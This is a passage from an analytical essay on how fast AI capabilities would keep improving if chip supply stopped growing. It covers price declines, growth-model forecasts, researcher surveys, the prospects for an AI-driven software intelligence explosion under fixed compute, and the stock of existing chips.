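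A fixed stock of chips might even help software become more efficient for a while. Engineers now spend much of their time getting each new generation of hardware to work efficiently. If no new generation arrived, they could spend longer tuning the old one.

### Falling prices

Software also makes existing abilities cheaper to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent.

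The price of a given level of capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors match it. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profits rather than better technology.

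Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes for April 2024 to November 2025. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so they assumed that competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. They then divided its price decline by the improvement in hardware and treated the rest as software. Their figures for the models with the best combinations of price and score give this rough breakdown, in which the yearly factors multiply:

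| Source of the price fall | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Software, including smaller models | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remainder, probably lower profit margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

These estimates are uncertain, and the software factor for science questions could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.8. Still, software seems to account for most of the price decline possible on the same chips, since hardware would contribute nothing and profit margins can fall only so far.

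The software row also includes a lot of distillation, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers the main reason for cheaper answers. As the best models improve, the small models that learn from them improve too, and pass levels that once required a large model. Developers can also cut running costs by training a small model for much longer than usual. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the computation per answer tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Some of the fall in prices has therefore come from extra training rather than new ideas, and on a fixed stock of chips these long runs would compete with other uses of the chips.

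Nearly all of these savings reach customers through new models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the price of a given quality of output falls by about 70 percent a year, while existing models keep roughly the same price and lose their customers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that list prices fall by about half each year after adjusting for quality, but by only a tenth for the same model. A training pause would therefore remove the usual source of cheaper AI, whereas developers could still release new models if compute stayed flat.

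Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models write much more text for each task. In the price data from 2024 and 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of getting the best available score rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. When they held spending constant, progress on the science questions was about half as fast, though progress on programming and mathematics slowed much less. Part of the apparent improvement in software at the frontier therefore comes from using more computation per answer.

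### How much would carry on

If the supply of chips stopped growing but research and training continued, today's AI abilities would almost certainly keep getting cheaper for several years. The savings would shrink as each ability aged and as small models caught up with the best ones.

The best models would probably improve too. Patel and Han's results show that gains from better data and methods add up at a constant scale, and post-training, which they did not test, may have improved faster. But the usual figures don't show how fast the best models would improve with flat compute, because they come from years when almost everything else was growing. Redwood Research cites 4.5-fold annual growth in the compute used for frontier training runs, and Tadepalli cites about 2.3-fold annual growth in OpenAI's staff. More chips allowed more experiments and also made existing methods more valuable.

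The past rate is therefore more of an optimistic case than a default. Redwood Research expected effective compute to grow about 16-fold a year, with 4.5-fold coming from software and the rest from larger training runs. If the software rate continued, developers with flat compute would need almost two years to match one year of progress at the old pace. At the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured, they would need about six years.

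## What growth models and surveys predict if compute stops growing

Both estimates, two years and six years, assume that software would keep improving at a steady rate after the supply of chips stopped growing. That is probably too optimistic, because experiments also need chips and the easiest improvements tend to come first. AI forecasters have estimated how much progress would slow by using economists' equations for research that gets harder as it goes on.

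### From compute to time horizon

The simplest of these models is the one by Whitfill and colleagues, which has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the time horizon in minutes, and F is whatever function turns effective compute (software efficiency, A, times training compute, C) into a time horizon. The second equation describes how software improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast A is rising at a given moment, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the speed of improvement, and if λ is 0.5, doubling E raises it by about 41 percent. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β.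 If β is 1, every doubling of A halves that growth rate unless researchers get more compute for experiments.

When E grows steadily, these two effects settle into a balance in which A grows λ/β times as fast as E. (All growth rates here are logarithmic, so a quantity that grows twice as fast doubles in half the time.) If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, the two equations combine into one:

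growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The new symbol, γ (gamma), is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent and methods stay the same. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents larger training runs, and λ/β represents the better methods that come from larger experiments. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates until 2025. From this, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was also constant, and they assume it will stay so. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

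Their estimate of γ is about 0.454, which means that doubling effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37 percent. For λ/β they use an estimate for OpenAI of about 0.95. With these values, larger training runs and better methods contribute almost equally, and both depend on compute. If compute stopped growing, the formula would eventually give no growth. But the formula describes a long-run balance, and the years just after a stop would look different.

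### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

Researchers can test the growth model without waiting for a slowdown. AI models in the same family share their training methods, so A is the same for all of them. If the growth model is right, a graph of time horizon against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, should be a straight line for each family, with the same slope for every family.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each come in several sizes. They inferred most time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, but they also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared-slope R², which would be 1 if every point lay exactly on its line, was 0.906.

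The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because all the Llama models were trained on the same collection of text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. To correct for this, the researchers calculated how much compute a training run with an efficient balance of model size and data would have needed to reach the same prediction error. The R² then rose to 0.949.

That is a good fit over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but the data come from only two families, and some flattening remained. A curve that let γ fall as compute increased fitted even better, with an R² of 0.972. More seriously, the test bears only on the first equation. It supports a steady relation between training compute and time horizon, but it does not test whether experiments drive software efficiency or how quickly ideas get harder to find, which are the assumptions that matter most when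 compute is flat.

### Forecasts for a slowdown

Compute growth is likely to slow somewhat even without a pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors would rather expand about tenfold at a time, checking the returns at each step, than pay for a thousandfold increase at once, so longer lead times slow investment growth.

To estimate the effect, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 and extended it to 2030 with the company's own spending forecasts. On that path, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI would be able to do tasks that take people a month, with 50 percent reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029, the date the old trend implies. It would reach 80 percent reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend implies. The delay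 is longer at 80 percent because more of the growth needed to reach that standard falls in the slow period. If γ declines, as the better-fitting curve suggests, the delays are longer. For tasks that take people a week, the delay would be seven years, compared with two in the main version.

These dates are already too late, because the forecast assumed that time horizons double every seven months, and the doubling time has since fallen to about four months. A faster trend brings all the dates forward and shortens the delays, since AI would pass more milestones before compute growth slows.

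The faster trend is also hard to reconcile with the model. When the doubling time fell from seven months to four, the growth rate rose by three-quarters. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, the growth rate of compute should have risen by three-quarters as well. But Ho observes that capability rose over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew, which suggests that something else contributed, perhaps better data or more reinforcement learning. The link between compute and capability therefore looks looser than the formula implies, at least over a year or two.

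### A worked example with flat compute

Whitfill and colleagues did not publish a forecast for a complete stop in compute growth, but their second equation has an exact solution for that case. The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose E stays at today's level and g is the current growth rate of A. Then A^β rises by the same amount every year, and after t years

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

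Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold yearly improvement, which makes g the natural logarithm of 3.5, or about 1.25. The 95 percent confidence interval for their estimate is wide, from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

| Years after compute stops growing | Efficiency gain if β = 1 | Efficiency gain if β = 0.5 | Gain on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 2 | 3.5-fold | 5.1-fold | 12-fold |
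| 5 | 7.3-fold | 17-fold | 525-fold |

In the first year, a developer with flat compute would still more than double its software efficiency, and outsiders might not notice that software progress had slowed. By the sixth year, annual efficiency growth would be only 17 percent if β is 1, or 33 percent if β is 0.5. Efficiency never stops rising in this equation, but its growth goes from exponential to something closer to linear.

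The effect on capability is larger, because training runs have stopped growing as well. With γ at 0.454, time horizons would grow from eight hours to about 20 hours in five years if β is 1, and to about 29 hours if β is 0.5. If they had kept doubling every seven months, they would have passed 3,000 hours in the same period.

Nobody knows the right value of β. If λ/β is about 0.95, the two columns correspond to λ near 1 and λ near 0.5, so extra experiments help less in the more optimistic column. This is because, if extra experiments never helped much, recent progress could have been rapid only if ideas were getting harder to find slowly.

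The starting rate may also be too high for a fixed stock of chips, because part of the past efficiency gain depended on ever larger training runs. If efficiency initially grew 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han measured at a fixed scale, it would rise only 3.3-fold in five years with β at 1, and 4.5-fold with β at 0.5.

### What researchers can do without more chips

The example leaves out the effect of adding researchers. Whitfill and colleagues include it in an extension of their model, where progress depends on both experimental compute and research staff, with about two-thirds of the weight on staff. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute.

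The relation is linear, so stopping compute growth would remove about 90 percent of the growth in the long run. The remaining 10 percent would last only while the company kept hiring at the same pace without adding chips. That seems unlikely, since the same investors pay for staff and chips.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives labour a much larger role, because it counts AI's work as labour. Its forecasts have three stages. In the first, the forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend to the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. In the second, AI matches the best human researchers in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The third begins when AI can do all the research on its own software.

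The calculation is the same in all three stages. Coding labour and experimental compute determine how many useful experiments a developer can run, and research effort is that number multiplied by research taste. Research effort then replaces E^λ in the equation for software efficiency. Coding labour and compute can only partly substitute for each other, so a developer that adds coders without adding chips ends up with coders waiting for chips. Under the default settings, even unlimited coding labour could raise research effort only about 15-fold.

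With Daniel Kokotajlo's preferred settings, the model he helped develop predicts an Automated Coder in 2030. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the predicted date moves to 2039, so progress that would have taken about three years takes twelve. If compute growth stops at the start of 2029 instead, the remaining progress takes about 2.2 years rather than 1.2.

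The fourfold slowdown comes mainly from slower software progress and the end of growth in training runs. The forecasters estimate, mostly from interviews and surveys, that ten times as much experimental compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold. At recent growth rates, compute accounts for roughly 70 percent of the growth in research effort, and staff account for the rest. Without compute growth, software progress would fall over some years to about 30 percent of its normal rate, averaging perhaps half over the first twelve years. The end of growth in training runs roughly halves the rate of overall progress again. Little changes at first because existing chips remain available, so a stop shortly before a milestone delays it much less.

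The worked example predicts a far larger slowdown. Even with β at 0.5, the time horizon would take nearly 80 years to grow as much as it does in three years of doubling every seven months. Part of the gap comes from other assumptions in the *AI Futures Model*, such as its forecast that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. But much of it probably arises because the worked example leaves out labour, and so assumes that AI researchers could not keep progress going on fixed chips. The *AI Futures Model* allows for the possibility that they could, so anyone who doubts this should expect a slowdown of much more than fourfold.

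Neither set of numbers is very reliable to the nearest year. The AI Futures Project says only some of its parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The December 2025 version of its model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous version did, mostly because the forecasters had changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research. Eli Lifland then moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, largely to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Within about three months, Kokotajlo had moved his median earlier.

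### When new methods cannot improve old training

A sudden cut in compute is a harsher case than a stop in growth, and it exposes a flaw in several forecasting models, including the original *AI Futures Model*. These models add up all the training computation a developer has ever done and multiply the total by today's software efficiency. Suppose a developer has used 100 units of computation to train a model and then finds a method that is twice as efficient. The formula immediately counts the 100 units as 200, although nobody has trained the model any further. In reality, the developer has to use new computation to benefit from the new method. If it uses 10 more units, they count as 20, and the total is 120.

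This matters little while compute is growing fast, because recent training makes up most of the total. But after a large cut, dividing the total by ten exaggerates the damage, because it assumes that the developer's best model has lost nine-tenths of its training. Leaving the total alone and multiplying it by ever better software understates the damage, because it assumes that old computation used methods researchers discovered later.

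A modified version of the *AI Futures Model* from 2026 fixes this by treating effective compute as a stock that new training adds to. If Q is the stock and T is the amount of training computation per year, then

dQ/dt = A × T

Each unit of computation counts at the efficiency of the methods available when it is used. A tenfold cut in T makes Q grow ten times more slowly at first. As software improves, each year's training adds more to Q, so its growth partly recovers. The recovery is incomplete because the cut also leaves fewer chips for experiments, which slows the growth of A.

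Suppose the tenfold cut reduces research effort by a factor f. Once growth has settled down, the overall slowdown is

N = f^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

If β is close to zero, N is close to f, and the slowdown comes only from what developers lose in research. If β is very large, the slowdown is close to tenfold. With β at 1 and f at 2.5, N is the square root of 25, or 5. The slowdown is larger than f because a developer with fewer chips needs better software to reach the same capability, and software gets harder to improve as it gets better.

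Simulations across the forecasters' range of assumptions gave a median slowdown of about sixfold from a tenfold cut, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5-fold to 8-fold. For a cut two years before the Automated Coder, the median was about fivefold. These figures compare the cut with a world in which compute and staff also stop growing, but stay at their existing levels. That freeze would itself slow progress, so a tenfold cut would slow it by more than sixfold relative to a world in which developers kept buying chips.

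The estimate may still be too low, because it assumes developers can always extend one continuous training run. Some advances require a new design that developers must train from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

A simple freeze looks milder in its early years if training is counted as a stock, because a developer with a fixed number of chips can add another year's computation to its best model every year, even without new ideas. The worked example leaves this out because every new model in it starts from scratch with the same amount of compute. The benefit would shrink over time, since each year's addition is a smaller share of the growing total, and it depends on old models continuing to improve with further training.

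### What AI researchers think would have happened with less

The value of f in these simulations comes partly from a poll of AI researchers. Larger surveys have asked a related question about the past. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues included it in their 2016 survey for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey drew responses from 352 machine learning researchers, about 21 percent of those contacted.

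AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated most of that survey with 738 researchers and had a response rate of 17 percent. In the relevant part, researchers considered a past with less of one input and answered the question, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?"

| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Hardware costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
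| Half as much effort on larger and more available training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much funding for academic and industry labs | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort, such as 500 people of the same quality instead of 1,000 | 25% |

The hardware question covered a period of unspecified length, while the others covered the previous decade. A 5-fold fall is roughly half of a 20-fold fall on a logarithmic scale, so respondents were imagining that computing got cheaper more slowly, not that it stopped getting cheaper. Even so, they thought this would have eliminated more than half of all progress, far more than losing half the researchers would have.

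This ranking broadly agrees with the growth models, but the sizes of the survey answers are hard to reconcile with them. In the first equation of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of both software efficiency and training compute halves the growth in capability, so the separate losses should add up to 50 percent. The losses from hardware and algorithms should add up to even less, because training compute grew partly through higher spending and not only through cheaper hardware. The survey medians for the two add up to 110 percent. Respondents may have counted indirect effects, such as cheap hardware making it easier to discover new algorithms. Each person also answered only some of the survey's questions, so the medians may come from different people.

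In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran a larger survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and received answers from 2,778 researchers, a response rate of 15 percent. Respondents again estimated that halving the decline in computing costs would have reduced AI progress more than halving any other input. Algorithms, which had tied for second in 2022, joined researcher effort at the bottom. More people than expected answered 0 or 100 percent, so the survey team suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

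Researchers' answers also depend heavily on wording. In the same 2023 survey, people asked for the year by which AI would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for probabilities in fixed years implied a date 34 years away. Because wording can change a direct forecast this much, it would be rash to rely on the difference between 50 and 60 percent in answers about a hypothetical past. The surveys are reasonable evidence that people in the field regard compute as a major cause of past progress, but weaker evidence of how much progress would continue if compute stopped growing. They also cover years before reasoning models, when AI did much less of the research.

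An earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), instead asked how much AI progress would speed up if every researcher had unlimited computing power. Most respondents expected an increase of at least 50 percent. Their answers again suggest that compute is important, but don't show what a shortage would do. Extra chips help a laboratory little once it has more than it can use, but a halt in deliveries would greatly slow one whose experiments are already waiting for chips.

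## Whether AI that does AI research could keep progress going on fixed chips

The worked example for flat compute left out the main reason to think progress might not fade. AI is starting to supply research labour, and that labour grows whenever software improves. A more efficient model lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they may find the next improvement sooner. If this loop is strong enough, progress would speed up with no new chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) call this outcome a software intelligence explosion and work out what it would take.

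### When each gain speeds up the next

Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. The ideas in the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Later ideas are harder to find, so the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes 50 percent longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing.

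Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The two researchers finish the second in a month and a half, and the four finish the third in a little over a month. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so the formula fits infinitely many doublings into eight months, though real software would reach some physical limit first.

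In both cases the workforce doubles whenever efficiency does, so progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. Eth and Davidson express this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. (In the growth models' research equation, r is λ/β, with AI labour as the input instead of experimental compute.) If S is the quality of software and R is all the research done so far, then

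S ∝ R^r

and each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, doubling the total research more than doubles software, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress is steady, and below 1 it fades.

Software can improve quickly for a while even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes software about 30 times better in under a year. If r is 3 instead, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and about a week.

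Estimates of r come from the past work of human researchers. For the efficiency of image recognition, Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates are 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a branch of mathematical optimisation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

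All of these figures come from periods when researchers were getting more compute. Eth and Davidson first raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, to include kinds of improvement the measurements miss, and then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the chips would be fixed. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and at 2 it takes about 30 percent less time.

The cut may need to be larger. Patel and Han measured a 1.57-fold yearly gain on fixed training budgets, which on a logarithmic scale is about 40 percent of the usual threefold rate. If r were also reduced to 40 percent of its estimated value, the newer estimates would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.5–0.8, and the loop would fade. This is only a rough check, because Patel and Han used small models and left out post-training, but it suggests the evidence for an r above 1 depends heavily on growing compute.

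### Researchers waiting for chips

The main objection to the loop is that ideas need testing, which takes compute. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But running these AI researchers would take up many of the chips, and they would all have to share the rest for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate constraints that could weaken the loop.

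How much this matters depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, better thinking can replace experiments. If they are complements, each is of little use without the other, just as extra cooks don't help much in a kitchen with one stove. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a developer minimising the cost of the same research output will use σ percent more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

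The table shows how research effort changes in a standard economic formula when the number of researchers grows and the chips stay the same. Labour and compute start out equally important.

| Growth in researchers | Growth in research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 100-fold | 2,550-fold |

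With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double research effort. The *AI Futures Model* similarly caps what coding labour can add at 15-fold.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the condition for an explosion in each case. If labour and compute are substitutes, r must still exceed 1. In the borderline case, r must exceed 2 if labour and compute are equally important. If they are complements, an explosion is possible only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. But then human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

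### Two estimates that point opposite ways

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ. They collected 27 data points on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, so they could see how far companies shifted towards it.

Counting research compute in the ordinary way, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When they instead counted experiments at the scale of the company's leading models, by dividing research compute by the compute used for training, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

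The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Leading models grew so quickly that testing an idea at their scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. This looks like a switch to a cheaper input when compute is priced per calculation, but like paying for something researchers could not replace when it is priced per large experiment.

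The data can't show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong as a result. The other estimate is fragile too, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across all such checks, but an estimate below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes.

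Even a precise estimate would come from years when staff and compute both grew. Nobody has observed a company whose research workforce grew a hundredfold while its chips stayed the same, and how companies responded to modest price changes may reveal little about such a case.

### Getting more from each experiment

Whether small experiments can substitute for large ones may matter more than any of these estimates. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to improve on this, for example by finding design flaws before a run starts and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. More efficient software also reduces the compute a given experiment needs. If researchers could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, they could test ideas at that scale without waiting for a data centre.

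But that helps only if researchers can still learn something useful from a model of GPT-3's size. Gundlach and colleagues found that the improvements that mattered most had their largest effects at large scale and could look unimpressive in small tests. If useful experiments always have to be close to the size of the best model, better software makes both the experiments and the main training run more efficient, but a company can still run only the same number of large experiments. It could run more by training a smaller main model, but that model would be less capable.

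Eth and Davidson also suggest that research could shift towards prompting and scaffolding, which need little compute. But one harness improved only slightly over 35 successive releases, which is a reason to doubt that such work could sustain many doublings. AI researchers would probably get more out of each experiment at first, since companies have had little reason to use compute efficiently while their chip supply was growing. It is unknown whether they could keep doing so, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed.

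### The time it takes to retrain

Even with enough chips for experiments, AI systems that do research often can't be improved by a new method until it is used to train a new model, and training a leading model takes about three months. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, finds that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

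The argument is that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Forethought's central estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers also have to halve the training time, which they can do with a sixth doubling that lets them train an equally capable model with half the compute. Needing six doublings instead of five makes acceleration take about 20 percent longer. Retraining has a much larger effect if the pace would otherwise double after one software doubling, because it raises the number needed from one to two.

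This assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought also modelled a more sudden case, in which AI takes over all research when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025 but training runs are still long. The table shows the months until capability becomes infinite in the model, which stands in for reaching the real limit, whatever that is.

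| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If training runs take 100 days, an explosion in under ten months requires extreme assumptions, like those in the bottom row. It is much more plausible if runs have already shortened to a month or less, or if large gains come from changes that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient inference.

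Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its model is based on the assumptions that the loop would accelerate and that developers can shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips. The note is a good answer to the claim that retraining makes an intelligence explosion impossible, but it doesn't address the objection about experiments. Chan and colleagues say there is still no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training would hold back progress.

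### What AI does in research today

AI already does a lot of the work inside the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. A follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated that in October agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March.

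Success rates vary widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of their tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents are also unreliable. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80 percent success was only about 12 minutes. Some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible, which would make agents look worse than they are.

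Task success is good evidence that AI can do more of the labour, but research doesn't speed up in proportion. If agents finished 46 percent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.85 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go only ten times as fast, because people would still do the remaining tenth. In practice, people also spend time on the tasks that agents complete. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, someone had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

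The remaining human work may also be the most important. OpenAI found that agents did very little high-level planning, and it expected the overall pace of progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent activity. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown significantly.

There is less evidence about the overall pace of progress. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reviewed the question in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. It found good evidence that AI was taking over research tasks, but limited evidence that this was speeding up capability growth. Anthropic's own benchmarks showed faster progress with its recent Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup. The institute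 also raised the possibility that full automation would only maintain the current rate of progress, because improvements get harder to find.

The case for a speedup has since grown stronger, because METR found that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

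If both estimates are right, AI assistance now adds about 0.8 times the old rate of progress. But when METR included other developers' models, it found a 1.4-fold speedup rather than a twofold one, which would put AI's contribution closer to 0.3 times the old rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one explanation METR considers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

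A speedup can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the industry's 2024 speedup to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and METR thinks causes other than AI contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

More importantly, none of these companies had a fixed stock of chips. METR's result makes it likely that AI labour already speeds up research when compute is growing, but it is little evidence of whether the same labour could make up for a lack of compute growth. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's contribution is still below the level needed for an explosion, though probably approaching it.

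### Which halts would stop the loop

If compute stayed flat, the whole loop of AI improving AI could continue, since AI systems could look for better methods and developers could train new models with them. Much of the loop could also continue during a pretraining pause. Developers could still do post-training, and they could use the chips no longer needed for pretraining to run experiments or more AI systems that do research.

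OpenAI saw a similar shift in August 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. The following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but an increase for other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. A rule that covers only some models or one stage of training may therefore redirect much of the research instead of stopping it. Requiring a waiting period before a new model can do research would slow the loop but not stop it.

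A training pause stops most of the feedback loop, because AI systems doing research couldn't train better successors. More efficient inference would still let more of them run on the same chips, but there is a limit to how efficiently a fixed model can run. A research freeze stops the loop completely if it applies to AI systems as well as human researchers, and a plateau ends it by definition.

The effect also depends on when compute stops growing. The fourfold slowdown in the *AI Futures Model* assumes a halt at the start of 2027, before AI can do all the research. If the halt came only after AI could do so, Eth and Davidson put the chance of an explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming nobody intervened. They estimate that even a fading feedback loop could produce about a year of progress at roughly the overall pace of early 2025, when compute was still growing. A government that wanted to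 slow AI by limiting chips would be much more likely to succeed if it acted before AI could do the research alone.

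## The chips, released models and known methods that a pause leaves in place

If training or chip sales stopped, data centres would still have a large stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, which researchers use as a unit of computing power. New chips take months to install, so 12 to 16 million were probably running. The stock had tripled in a year, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that it grew 2.6-fold over a more recent year.

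Five leading AI developers together probably had less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory at about a million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. The world's other AI chips run smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image generators and the systems that choose what people see on social media. A pause that bound only those five companies would probably leave out most of the world's AI chips.

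Chips also stay useful for years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that developers publish the last frontier model trained on a leading chip about 3.9 years after the chip's release, ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs. Developers switch mainly because newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity, so they would have much less reason to replace old chips if no newer ones arrived. How long the hardware physically survives is disputed, but sales have grown so fast that most existing chips are less than two years old, so few would wear out in the first years of a halt.

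### Moving research chips to customers

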